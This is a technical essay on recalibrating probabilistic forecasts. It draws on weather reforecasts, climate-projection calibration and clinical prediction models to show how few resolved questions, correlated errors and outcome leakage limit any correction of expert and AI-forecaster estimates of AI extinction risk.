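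The corrected forecasts were much more accurate than the uncorrected ones from the weather service's newer model, which had a finer grid. Better calibration accounted for some of the gain, but most came from better discrimination, which a recalibration map cannot improve. The method improved discrimination by adding local rainfall records, which reflect the effects of mountains too small for the model to represent. For a storm in December 1996, the model predicted record rain both near Mount Shasta in California and at Medford in Oregon. Correcting against the archive raised the forecast for Mount Shasta, where the model usually predicted too little rain, and lowered it for Medford, where it usually predicted too much. A single recalibration map for both places could not have raised one forecast and lowered the other.

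The value of a long archive depended on the event. For 2.5 mm of rain in a day, 24 years of hindcasts were hardly better than three. For 25 mm, the longer archive clearly helped, because similar past forecasts were rarer. Working with a second model, Hamill, Hagedorn and Whitaker (2008) also found, in *Calibration of Probabilistic ECMWF and GFS Temperature and Precipitation Forecasts Using Reforecasts*, that short-term temperature forecasts did not need a large archive, but rain forecasts and longer-range temperature forecasts benefited from one.

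Even an average error can take years to measure. Hamill and colleagues estimated the model's temperature bias above a point near Kansas City separately for each of 23 years, using 31 days around each date. At most forecast horizons and times of year, the estimates varied between years by more than the bias itself. Someone with only one year of data could easily have corrected the forecasts in the wrong direction.

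In a published comment also titled *Reforecasts*, Glahn (2008) doubted that a long record of forecasts from an old, coarse model was worth more than perhaps five years of forecasts from the model in use. Glahn noted that the comparison was between corrected and uncorrected forecasts, and that almost any reasonable correction would have improved the forecasts. A bias found in the coarse model might also come from its coarseness and be absent from the current one. Only tests could settle the matter, and each result would apply only to the situation tested. Glahn agreed that it would be wise to run any new model on a few past years before putting it into service.

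No comparable archive can exist for human experts. The XPT's participants cannot forecast the 1990s as if they did not know what happened, and AI forecasters' training data may contain the answers to past questions. People also change between forecasts. If an expert has revised their view of AI since October 2022, their old errors may no longer be a guide to their new ones, as with a weather model that has been upgraded.

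### Extreme weather

Corrections work less well for extremes, even with decades of data. Hamill and colleagues state that their method will never predict a record-breaking event, because it can only return amounts that have already fallen. They suggest other methods for near-record events. Ensemble regression does not have this limit, because it uses a normal distribution, which gives some probability to any amount. But the probability it gives to extreme amounts depends on the distribution's assumed shape, and there are few observations to check that shape against.

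Errors in the stated uncertainty also matter far more for extreme events than for ordinary ones. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast one, an event forecast at 16% really has a 25% chance, about 1.6 times as high, while an event forecast at 0.13% has a 2.3% chance, about 17 times as high. A correction could therefore look accurate on ordinary days and still leave an error this large for extreme events.

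Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) studied forecasts of UK wind speeds in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*. They found that advanced statistical methods, trained in the usual way, gave poorly calibrated forecasts of extreme winds. Training that put more weight on extremes improved those forecasts but made forecasts of ordinary winds less well calibrated. A rule that works well for common events may therefore be wrong for rare ones, even when the same forecaster is predicting the same quantity. The extreme winds had at least occurred often enough for calibration to be measured, which is not true of human extinction.

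### Using seasonal forecasts to correct climate projections

Climate scientists face a problem closer to that of forecasting AI catastrophe, because they make projections for the end of the century and cannot wait to see if they are right. In *Toward seamless prediction*, Palmer, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2008) proposed correcting these projections using the track record of seasonal forecasts, which come from similar models and can be checked within months. Under their proposal, scientists would trust the climate projections for a region less if the seasonal forecasts for that region were badly calibrated.

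The proposal addresses errors that all the models share. In the slides *Towards the Seamless Prediction of Weather and Climate*, Palmer calls these "uncertainty of the second kind" and considers them more insidious than disagreement between models. Disagreement makes the uncertainty visible, whereas models that all misrepresent the same weather pattern can agree on a wrong forecast. Experts who rely on the same mistaken assumption can likewise agree on a wrong estimate.

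Seasonal forecasts often estimate the probability that a season will be as dry as the driest third of past seasons, so the base rate is one in three. To correct these forecasts, researchers first group past ones by stated probability and plot how often a dry season followed. The points lie along a line with a slope of 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, and along a flatter line if they are overconfident.

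Suppose the line passes through one-third on both axes and has a slope of 0.5. A climate model that projects a 60% chance of dry summers late in the century is then corrected to

1/3 + 0.5 × (0.60 − 1/3) = 47%

This is a recalibration map with a slope below 1, applied to probabilities instead of log-odds. It pulls every projection towards 33%, the frequency in the past record, and therefore towards no climate change.

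Palmer and colleagues demonstrated the method on rainfall projections used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They discounted the models' strong projections for dry winters in northern Europe because the seasonal forecasts there were poorly calibrated. An earlier summary of the work, *Reliability of Climate-Change Projections of Precipitation* (Weisheimer, Palmer and colleagues, 2007), reports that the corrections were particularly large over Europe. It gives the example of deciding whether Britain needs a national water grid after two dry winters in southern England. Shrinking an overconfident projection could change such a decision.

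Scaife, Buontempo and colleagues (2009) published a comment on the proposal, also titled *Toward seamless prediction*, and Palmer's team replied in the same issue. A later paper by two of that team cites both the original article and the reply for a limited version of the claim, that correcting for poor seasonal calibration is necessary for reliable climate projections but not sufficient. A model that forecasts seasons well might still fail over a century, because slow changes in the ocean hardly affect a three-month forecast.

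A climate model may not need to make accurate seasonal forecasts for its long-term projections to be reliable. A seasonal forecast may go wrong because the model began with an inaccurate picture of the atmosphere. That error has little bearing on a projection for the 2080s, which depends much more on greenhouse gas levels, so discounting the projection because of it would be a mistake.

### A test against an artificial future

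Matsueda, Weisheimer and Palmer tested the idea in *Calibrating Climate Change Time-Slice Projections with Estimates of Seasonal Forecast Reliability* (2016). Since nobody can observe the late twenty-first century, they ran a Japanese atmospheric model with a fine grid of 20 km and treated its results for 2075–99 as the truth. They used the same model with a coarse grid of 180 km to produce the projections to be corrected. They made seasonal hindcasts with the coarse version for 1979–2003, measured their calibration against the fine version and used the result to correct the coarse version's projections.

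The correction brought projections closer to the artificial truth in most cases, and it helped more for June to August than for December to February. The largest gain was a 34% reduction in error for dry summers around the Mediterranean, where the coarse version greatly exaggerated the drying.

These results are less impressive than they appear. Matsueda and colleagues chose how strongly to apply the correction in each region by checking which strength came closest to the artificial truth, which a real forecaster would not have. The options included no correction at all, so the chosen one could never do worse than the original projection. For winters in eastern North America and the Amazon basin, no correction was the best choice. The Mediterranean result is more convincing because the best choice there was the full correction that the seasonal hindcasts implied.

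The size of the gain was also not apparently related to how badly calibrated the seasonal hindcasts were. If poor seasonal calibration were a good guide to errors in long-range projections, one would expect the worst-calibrated regions to gain most.

The test was easier than reality in two other ways. Both versions used the same sea temperatures and sea ice, so the coarse version could not be wrong about slow changes in the ocean. Both were also versions of one model, so they would share any mistake in how it represents the climate. Matsueda and colleagues therefore describe the test as covering only fast processes, such as cloud formation.

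The proposal is plausible because of fast processes such as cloud formation. A climate model uses the same equations for clouds next summer and clouds in 2080, so an error in those equations affects both forecasts. It is less clear what an expert's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and of human extinction have in common. General overconfidence could affect both, but a mistaken belief about whether advanced AI would seek power might affect only the extinction forecast.

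Climate scientists can also use a long record of the same quantity they want to project. O'Reilly (2020) took three calibration methods designed for forecasts of weeks to seasons, fitted them to European climate observations from 1920 to 2016, and tested them on projections for the next 40 to 50 years. With this approach, scientists don't have to assume that errors carry over from one horizon to another through a different forecasting system. But it requires nearly a century of measurements, and no such record exists for the danger from AI.

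### Emergent constraints

A different approach compares climate models with one another. Researchers look for something measurable today that predicts, across the models, how much each model's climate will change. They then measure it in the real world and use the relationship to estimate future change. They call this relationship an emergent constraint because it emerges from the collection of models and constrains which projections are believable.

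The best-known example is snow albedo feedback, in which melting snow uncovers darker ground that absorbs more sunlight and causes further warming. Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback in future climate change*, found that models with a strong feedback each spring also have a strong feedback over the coming century. Satellites can measure the spring feedback, so researchers can use these measurements to judge which models to believe. The relationship also makes physical sense, because both cases involve the same snow and ground.

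Many other emergent constraints have weakened in newer models. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, examined 11 published constraints on how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Researchers had mostly found these relationships in one generation of climate models. In the next generation, nearly all were weaker, many much weaker, and the resulting warming ranges were 51% wider on average. The newer models represent clouds differently, which probably explains much of the change. Some of the original relationships may also have been coincidences among a small number of models.

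Someone could look for a similar relationship among the XPT's experts by checking which answers to the shorter-run questions go with high estimates of extinction, then use the outcomes of those questions to judge which experts to believe. But with 45 such questions and about 30 AI experts, a search at the usual 5% significance level would turn up about two relationships by chance alone. Even a genuine relationship would be weaker evidence than the one for snow. Climate models embody known physical laws, so a pattern across them can reflect how the climate works, while a pattern across experts may reflect only which beliefs tend to go together.

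### Which conditions carry over

The table lists the conditions that make corrections work for daily weather forecasts and shows which of them hold for climate projections and for expert estimates of AI catastrophe.

| Condition | Daily weather | Climate projections | Expert estimates of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is a number and the outcome has a clear definition | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the XPT |
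| Several forecasts of the same event are available | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes arrive in time to correct the next forecast | Yes, within days | No | No |
| There are many past forecasts of the same quantity at the same horizon | Yes | No | No |
| The forecaster stays the same between the record and the new forecast | Yes, until the next upgrade | Yes, if the model is kept fixed | No, people learn and change their minds |
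| Hindcasts can lengthen the record | Yes | Yes, for past seasons and decades | No, for human forecasters |
| The record includes events like the one forecast | Yes, except for record-breaking weather | In part | No |
| Known laws connect the past cases with the future one | Yes | Largely | No |

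## How few resolved questions lead to a false correction

With only 38 resolved XPT questions to fit a correction to, even perfectly calibrated forecasters will often appear to need one, and applying it would make their forecasts worse.

Suppose a calibrated group gives a probability of either 20% or 80% on each of 38 independent questions. On average, the outcome the group thought more likely will occur on about 30 of them. The table shows the slope of a straight-line map with no intercept when it is fitted to slightly different results, and how that slope would change the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100.

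| Questions where the likelier outcome occurred | Fitted slope | 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.65 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 33 | 1.36 | 0.9% |

Luck alone would give this group 27 or fewer, or 33 or more, about a third of the time. A difference of only six questions between the top and bottom rows changes the corrected estimate by a factor of 11.

### The standard error of the slope

The standard error of a slope is roughly how far the fitted value tends to fall from the true one through luck. It can be worked out from the log score. Let x be the log-odds of the stated probability p, and let q be the corrected probability, so that logit(q) = bx. A small change in b changes the log score on one question at the rate (q − o)x, and that rate itself changes by q(1 − q)x². Statisticians add up this last quantity over all the questions and call the total the information. If the true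 slope is 1, q equals p, and so

information = Σ p(1 − p)x²

standard error of b = 1/√information

A forecast of 20% or 80% has log-odds of −1.39 or 1.39, so each question contributes 0.16 × 1.92 = 0.31. Thirty-eight such questions contribute 11.7, which gives a standard error of 0.29.

Around a slope of 1, the 95% range (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from 0.43 to 1.57. Slopes in that range turn a 3% estimate into anything from about 0.4% to 18%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% into anything from 0.016% to 8.5%. This is an illustration using forecasts chosen for convenience, not an estimate from the XPT's data. Estimating the corrected odds for the 3% estimate to within a factor of two in either direction would require about 310 independent questions of this kind.

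Many real questions are less informative. A forecast at 40% contributes only 0.04, about an eighth as much as one at 20%. A forecast at 50% contributes nothing, because it stays at 50% whatever the slope.

The illustration also assumes that the intercept is known to be zero. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, give the formula for the usual case, in which the same data have to determine both numbers. With w short for p(1 − p), it is

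(standard error of b)² = Σw / (Σw Σwx² − (Σwx)²)

If the group had given 10% to half of the 38 questions and 30% to the other half, the slope's standard error would be 0.68. The 95% range would then include negative slopes, which would assign the highest corrected probabilities to the events the group thought least likely. The two forecasts are too close together to show how steeply the frequency of events rises with the stated probability. If every forecast had been 20%, the fraction's denominator would be zero and the record could not determine a slope.

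### How much data medical researchers ask for

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a model that predicts patients' risks. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 100 patients who had the event and 100 who did not. Snell, Archer and colleagues tested this rule on simulated patients in *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) and found it unreliable. With about 50 events, the 95% range for the slope was more than 0.5 wide in every scenario. When the predicted risks were close together, it was more than 1 wide even with 500 events. In the illustration with 38 questions, the range is 1.15 wide.

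Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show that a small sample can make an accurate model look badly wrong. They took a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital and simulated patients whose true risks matched its predictions exactly. They then drew 100 samples of 100 patients and plotted a calibration curve for each. For patients to whom the model had given a risk below 5%, the curves put the risk anywhere from zero to about 30%.

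Riley and colleagues calculated that estimating the slope to within a range 0.3 wide would require 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. Narrowing the range to 0.2 would require 2,137 patients.

### One surprise can affect many questions

These calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, which is not true of questions about AI. If research speeds up unexpectedly, AI systems will do better than expected in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension all at once.

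This is apparently what happened in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts with results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI did better than expected on all four. Superforecasters had given the observed outcomes probabilities between 2.3% and 20.1%. If the four results were independent, those probabilities imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, so they were almost certainly badly wrong. If a single surprise about the pace of progress caused all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, which is still evidence against the forecasts, but much weaker.

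Forecasters have since made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. The overestimates came mostly from the leaders of AI companies and were slight.

Statisticians allow for related observations with a number called the design effect:

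design effect = 1 + (n − 1)r

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between the errors on any two of them. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative. With r = 0.2, the design effect for 38 questions is 8.4, so they are equivalent to roughly 4.5 independent questions. The standard error of the slope rises from 0.29 to 0.85, and the 95% range runs from about −0.7 to 2.7, so a record like this provides almost no information about the right correction.

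Adding questions about the same period barely helps. With the same correlation, 1,000 questions count as 5.0 independent ones. More information has to come from questions that different surprises could affect, such as those about other subjects or later years.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and 38 questions are too few to measure it well. The XPT's questions also cover several subjects. If they fell into four unrelated subjects of equal size, with a correlation of 0.2 within each, they would count as about 14 independent questions.

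A shared surprise distorts the map in different ways depending on the forecasts. Unexpectedly fast progress makes more of the events happen, whatever probability forecasters gave them. If half the forecasts are at 20% and half at 80%, the effects on the slope largely cancel out, and the surprise mainly distorts the intercept. If nearly all the forecasts are below 50% and the intercept is fixed at zero, the surprise distorts only the slope.

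### Flexible maps fit more of the luck

Maps with more numbers to fit are more prone to false corrections. When forecasters are already calibrated, a standard approximation is that each fitted number improves the average log score on the n old questions by about 1/(2n), purely by fitting chance variation in the outcomes, and worsens the score on new questions by about the same amount.

With 38 questions, each number fitted to already calibrated forecasts would appear to improve the log score by 0.013 on those questions, and would worsen it by about the same amount on new ones. Calibrated forecasts of 20% and 80% have an average log score of 0.50, so for a correction with only a slope, the apparent gain and the real loss are each nearly 3%. For beta calibration, which fits three numbers, each is about 8%.

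Under the same approximation, a fitted slope improves new forecasts, on average, only if the true slope differs from 1 by more than one standard error. In the illustration, the true slope would have to be below 0.71 or above 1.29.

Isotonic regression is even more sensitive to luck. If a calibrated group gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, there is a 35% chance that none happens. If none does, the method may turn every 10% forecast into 0%. Riley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 200 events and 200 non-events for flexible calibration curves, but note that no single rule suits every model. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* likewise recommends revising a whole medical model only when the sample is large, and finds that simple recalibration may be enough otherwise.

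### Choosing which questions count

Analysts' choices also affect the result. Many XPT questions asked for a quantity, which an analyst has to turn into a yes-or-no question before fitting this kind of map. For example, the experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. If the analyst asks whether the cost would be below $5, the experts were probably confident and wrong, but with a threshold of $10 they were probably confident and right. Both thresholds are reasonable, but they push the slope in opposite directions.

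An analyst must also decide whether forecasts for 2024 and 2025 count as two questions, and whether to include events that almost everyone expected not to happen.

A critic called Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI "near chance". The forecasting platform replied that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, and that one way to reach the critic's result was to count only a small subset of the questions.

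If an analyst tried ten independent ways of selecting the questions, each with a 5% chance of showing a bias that isn't there, the chance of finding at least one such bias would be about 40%. Real selections overlap, so the actual chance would be lower. Analysts can limit the problem by publishing their rules for choosing questions before they see the outcomes. They can still do this for the XPT questions due in 2030, but not for those that have already resolved.

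### Shrinking the map towards no change

A cautious analyst can apply only part of the fitted correction. This means moving the slope towards 1, which is different from moving the forecasts towards 50%. A standard formula is

cautious slope = 1 + k(b − 1), where k = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the fitted slope b, and τ (tau) is how far the true slopes of comparable groups typically lie from 1. As the record grows, SE shrinks and k rises from near zero to near 1, at which point the analyst applies nearly the whole correction.

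Suppose the fitted slope is 1.5, which would turn 3% into 0.5%. The table shows the cautious correction instead.

| Assumed τ | 38 independent questions | 38 questions that count as 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The estimates now depend heavily on τ, which has to come from outside the record. The slopes of about 1.2 to 4 from earlier studies are only a rough guide, because they came from individual forecasts or averages of large crowds. Shrinking also treats "no correction" as the best starting guess, so if the experts are badly miscalibrated, the method will leave most of their error uncorrected until more questions resolve.

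Shrinking does not remove the effect of luck either. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* describes medical models fitted with two methods that shrink estimates, using data from 752 patients, 53 of whom died. When the researchers refitted the models to resampled data, individual patients' predicted risks still varied noticeably.

Researchers sometimes apply a correction in full even when they estimated it from very little data. In *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, a study of organophosphate pesticide poisoning, the slope was 0.547 in a test group of 42 patients. The researchers multiplied all the model's coefficients by 0.547 and then refitted its intercept. With so few patients, much of that correction could be due to chance.

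### Pooling forecasters and leaving out subjects

A hierarchical model fits a map for each forecaster but assumes that the forecasters resemble one another. The fewer questions someone has answered, the more the model moves their slope from the one their own record would give toward the group's. This gives more stable estimates than fitting each person separately, and it uses the data to help estimate how much forecasters differ.

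Pooling the experts' forecasts doesn't add resolved questions. A surprise that caught every expert would look like a shared bias, and a model that treated the forecasts as independent would give that bias a very narrow margin of error. A better model also includes an error term for each question and each subject, but its estimate of the group's slope is nearly as uncertain as an estimate made without pooling.

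Testing a map on questions left out of the fit can also mislead. If the analyst leaves out one AI benchmark and fits the map on the others, the same surprise affects both the omitted result and the results used in the fit. The map will therefore seem to predict the omitted result well, even if the next surprise goes the other way. A fairer test leaves out all the AI questions together, then all the energy questions, and so on.

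In the XPT, such a test could detect a bad map. Forecasters expected too much progress in renewable hydrogen and carbon capture and too little in AI, so an intercept fitted to the climate technology questions would lower forecasts of AI progress that were already too low. But the test gives few results, because the resolved questions cover only a handful of subjects. These results may be enough to reject a map that fails badly, but they are too few to show that another one works.

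### AI forecasters as a source of long track records

AI forecasters can ease the shortage of data because a researcher can put thousands of questions to one system. In principle, the researcher can also get hindcasts by asking it about the past, much as meteorologists do with reforecasts. With 5,000 independent questions forecast at 20% or 80%, the standard error of the slope would fall to 0.026. If the estimated slope were 1, applying its 95% range to a 3% forecast would give corrected values between 2.5% and 3.5%.

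In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (top human forecasters) on standard questions. The comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024.

Live tournaments on Metaculus avoid that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots scored −0.26 points per question against the professionals, where zero is a tie, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

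In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' forecasts to clients, disputes that the ForecastBench result shows general parity. It argues that even some of the benchmark's "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, can be answered from sports databases or climate records. It also points out that the top systems may be largely reproducing market prices. In that case, a map fitted to their record would correct the market's errors. That would be of little use for human extinction, because no market could pay out on it.

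Recalibration has often helped AI forecasters, though not all the systems described earlier. In Metaculus's tournaments, a straight-line map improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, a bias that an intercept could reduce.

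### Known outcomes leak into hindcasts

Hindcasts are only useful if the AI system doesn't know what happened. Its training data may include the outcome, and a search engine can reveal it even when the researcher restricts results to dates before the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search that returns an explanation of how the US Electoral College works, a result that was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

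The way questions are chosen can also reveal their answers. Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before 2040?" Every one of them must have resolved yes, because a "no" cannot be known until 2040. When researchers write questions from old news reports, they tend to ask about what turned out to be newsworthy, and forecasters at the time could not have known what that would be.

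Leaked outcomes change the correction fitted to a system's forecasts as well as its accuracy score. Suppose a system gives 80% to events that happen 95% of the time, because it has partial information about the outcomes. The system looks underconfident, and the fitted slope in log-odds is 2.1. Applying that slope to a question whose answer nobody knows would turn a forecast of 3% into 0.06%.

Removing the leaked questions is difficult. Spiro asked the three models 568 resolved Metaculus questions and marked a question as probably leaked if all three were more than 95% sure of the correct answer. This rule removed 27.1% of the questions, but the models may have found some of these easy, and it never removes a question that they got confidently wrong. The remaining record therefore makes them look more overconfident than they are, and a map fitted to it would have too low a slope. *Temporal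 Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes scores adjusted for leakage, but an adjusted average score doesn't provide the individual forecasts free of leakage that are needed to fit a map.

The safest track records come from questions that were still open when the system answered them. These records take time to build up, and the questions that resolve quickly have short horizons.

### Different AI models make similar errors

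Asking many different models also adds little evidence, because their errors are correlated. Spiro found an average pairwise correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three models, and 0.78 without the questions marked as leaked. By the design effect formula, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1.3.

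Spiro notes that the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from a different study. Part of the 0.77 correlation is also due to how hard the questions were. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, since both errors would depend only on the outcome. Models released since then may differ more from one another.

Metaculus results from spring 2026 also suggest that adding more models soon stops helping. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did worse, although they also included weaker bots.

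AI forecasters share the human error that matters most here, which is underestimating AI progress. The best forecasters of both kinds have done so every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. A system that has answered 5,000 questions may have a precisely measured slope for elections and share prices, but its errors about AI still come from a few years in which progress was faster than almost anyone expected.

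## Why ordinary track records say little about small probabilities

Even a track record of 5,000 questions may contain very little evidence about forecasts below 1%, because most forecasting questions concern events with a fair chance of happening. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters could greatly exaggerate small risks without harming their scores. They separately objected that human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases.

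### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below 1%. How many questions must each answer for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score?

Take the log score first, and write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The forecasters differ only when the true probability p is below ε. If the event happens, G scores better than F by ln(ε/p), because G gave it a higher probability. If it doesn't happen, G scores worse by about ε − p. On average, G is therefore worse by about

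p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

This gap averages ε/4, or 0.0025, for p between 0 and ε. But only 1% of the questions have true probabilities that low, so the average gap over all questions is ε²/4, or 0.000025.

Luck produces much larger differences than this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N). For that difference to be smaller than the gap, N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million. With the Brier score, the gap shrinks to the order of ε³, and N rises to 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

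These are rough orders of magnitude that ignore constant factors. In a full calculation, the variance of a single log score is 0.25, and the difference between two separate averages has twice the variance of one. For F to win 95% of the time, the gap has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so

N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

On their own assumptions, then, Narayanan and Kapoor understated the number of questions needed for the log score.

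### Giving both forecasters the same questions

The number is so large mainly because F and G answer different questions. F might get harder questions than G, or have worse luck with events that both would have put at 40%. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on the 99% where they agree, so luck on those questions would cancel out.

What remains is luck on the questions with true probabilities below 1%, mostly from the few events that happen. The variance of the difference in log scores falls to about ε²/4, which happens to equal the average gap. The calculation becomes

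N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 110,000

Only about 1,100 of these 110,000 questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing, so an analyst who asked only about such unlikely events would need about 1,100 questions. The table compares the designs.

| Design | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, rough order of magnitude | 100 million | 1 trillion |
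| Different questions, full calculation | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is slightly optimistic because the calculation uses a normal approximation, which is rough when only five or six events would happen in 1,100 such questions.

Comparing forecasters on the same questions is already common practice. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, tests the differences between AI systems question by question, because giving each system its own margin of error can hide a small but consistent advantage.

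Systematic overestimation of small risks is almost impossible to detect from ordinary track records. The XPT has only 38 resolved questions, and no human forecaster is likely to answer 110,000. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that it is "simply empirically undetectable", because an AI forecaster, and perhaps a well-funded team of people, could answer 1,100 questions about unlikely events.

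Larger errors in probabilities near 50% are far easier to detect. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers a forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points about events with a true probability of 50%. This forecaster would beat a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions, but only 2% of the time over 400.

### Smaller risks and other scoring rules

If every question's true probability is below G's minimum, ε, the number of questions needed is roughly 11/ε. That is about 1,100 questions for a minimum of 1%, 110,000 for 1 in 10,000, and 11 million for 1 in a million.

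Seismologists have a similar problem when they compare earthquake models. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) compares two models across 10,000 combinations of place, period and magnitude. One model gave each combination a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and the other gave 1 in 3,000. A test using the log score identified the correct model only 30% of the time when it was the first and 15% of the time when it was the second. In nearly all other cases, the test could not choose between them.

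A different scoring rule would hardly help. In this example, Serafini and colleagues show that the difference in scores depends only on how many earthquakes happen, about ten under one model and three under the other. MacKay describes a rule suited to rare events, which pays a forecaster who states probability q

1 − q if there is no earthquake

1 − q + ln(q) if there is one

For small probabilities, this rule distinguishes between forecasters almost exactly as the log score does, so it would need about as many questions.

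Checking a whole range of extreme outcomes takes even more data than checking a single small probability. *Assessing the Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Hannaoui, 2026) examines forecasts of US flu hospital admissions, for which 56 weeks of data include only about one week in the top 1%. In the paper's simulations, checking calibration beyond the 95th percentile took about 100,000 observations, even though the forecasts were perfect. Some flu models had similar overall scores but very different calibration for extreme weeks.

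### The rule of three

No real forecaster is perfect, so an analyst has no F to compare with G, but can check G's probabilities against outcomes. If each of n independent events has probability p, the chance that none happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is 3.0.

If none of 300 patients has had a particular complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is 3/300, or 1%. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

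The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is evidence against the 1%, because a calibrated forecaster would see this result only 5% of the time. The table shows how many events would all have to not happen to give equally strong evidence against probabilities as small as the XPT's estimates of AI extinction.

| Stated probability | Where it appears in the XPT | Questions needed, with no event |
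|---|---|---|
| 3% | AI experts, by 2100 | 100 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, by 2100 | 790 |
| 0.03% | Superforecasters, by 2050 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001% | Superforecasters, by 2030 | 3 million |

Testing a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions. The XPT's 38 resolved questions would be too few to test even a probability of 3%. If all 38 had concerned equally unlikely events and none had happened, the upper limit on each event's probability would still have been about 8%.

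A set of questions about unlikely events can expose gross overestimation, but it cannot determine the size of a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of one forecaster who puts AI extinction at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose each gave their same probability to 300 other events, and none happened. The first would appear to have overestimated those events, but the result would barely favor one in a million over 1 in 10,000. The chance that none would happen is 97% if each has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and almost 100% if each has a probability of one in a million.

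Gross underestimation is easier to detect. If events that a forecaster puts at 1 in 10,000 happen 1% of the time, about three of the 300 will happen. A calibrated forecaster would have only a 3% chance of seeing even one.

These calculations again assume independent questions. Three hundred questions about bank failures in the same year would count for far fewer.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the risk. Drug regulators require companies to use the rule of three for side effects that no patient had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

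Bayesian statisticians estimate the risk by combining the data with a prior, which describes their earlier beliefs. With no events in 300 questions, two standard priors meant to be neutral give average estimates of 0.33% and 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that neutral priors can conflict in this way and recommends putting all available information into the prior. But for AI extinction, much of that information would be the expert judgement the analyst is trying to check.

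### Whether scoring rules encourage exaggeration

Scoring rules might also give forecasters a reason to overstate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the log score penalizes underestimating a rare event much more than overestimating it. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses an average of 0.010 per question, while one who says one in a million when the truth is 1% loses 0.082. They infer that a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should report the high end of their range.

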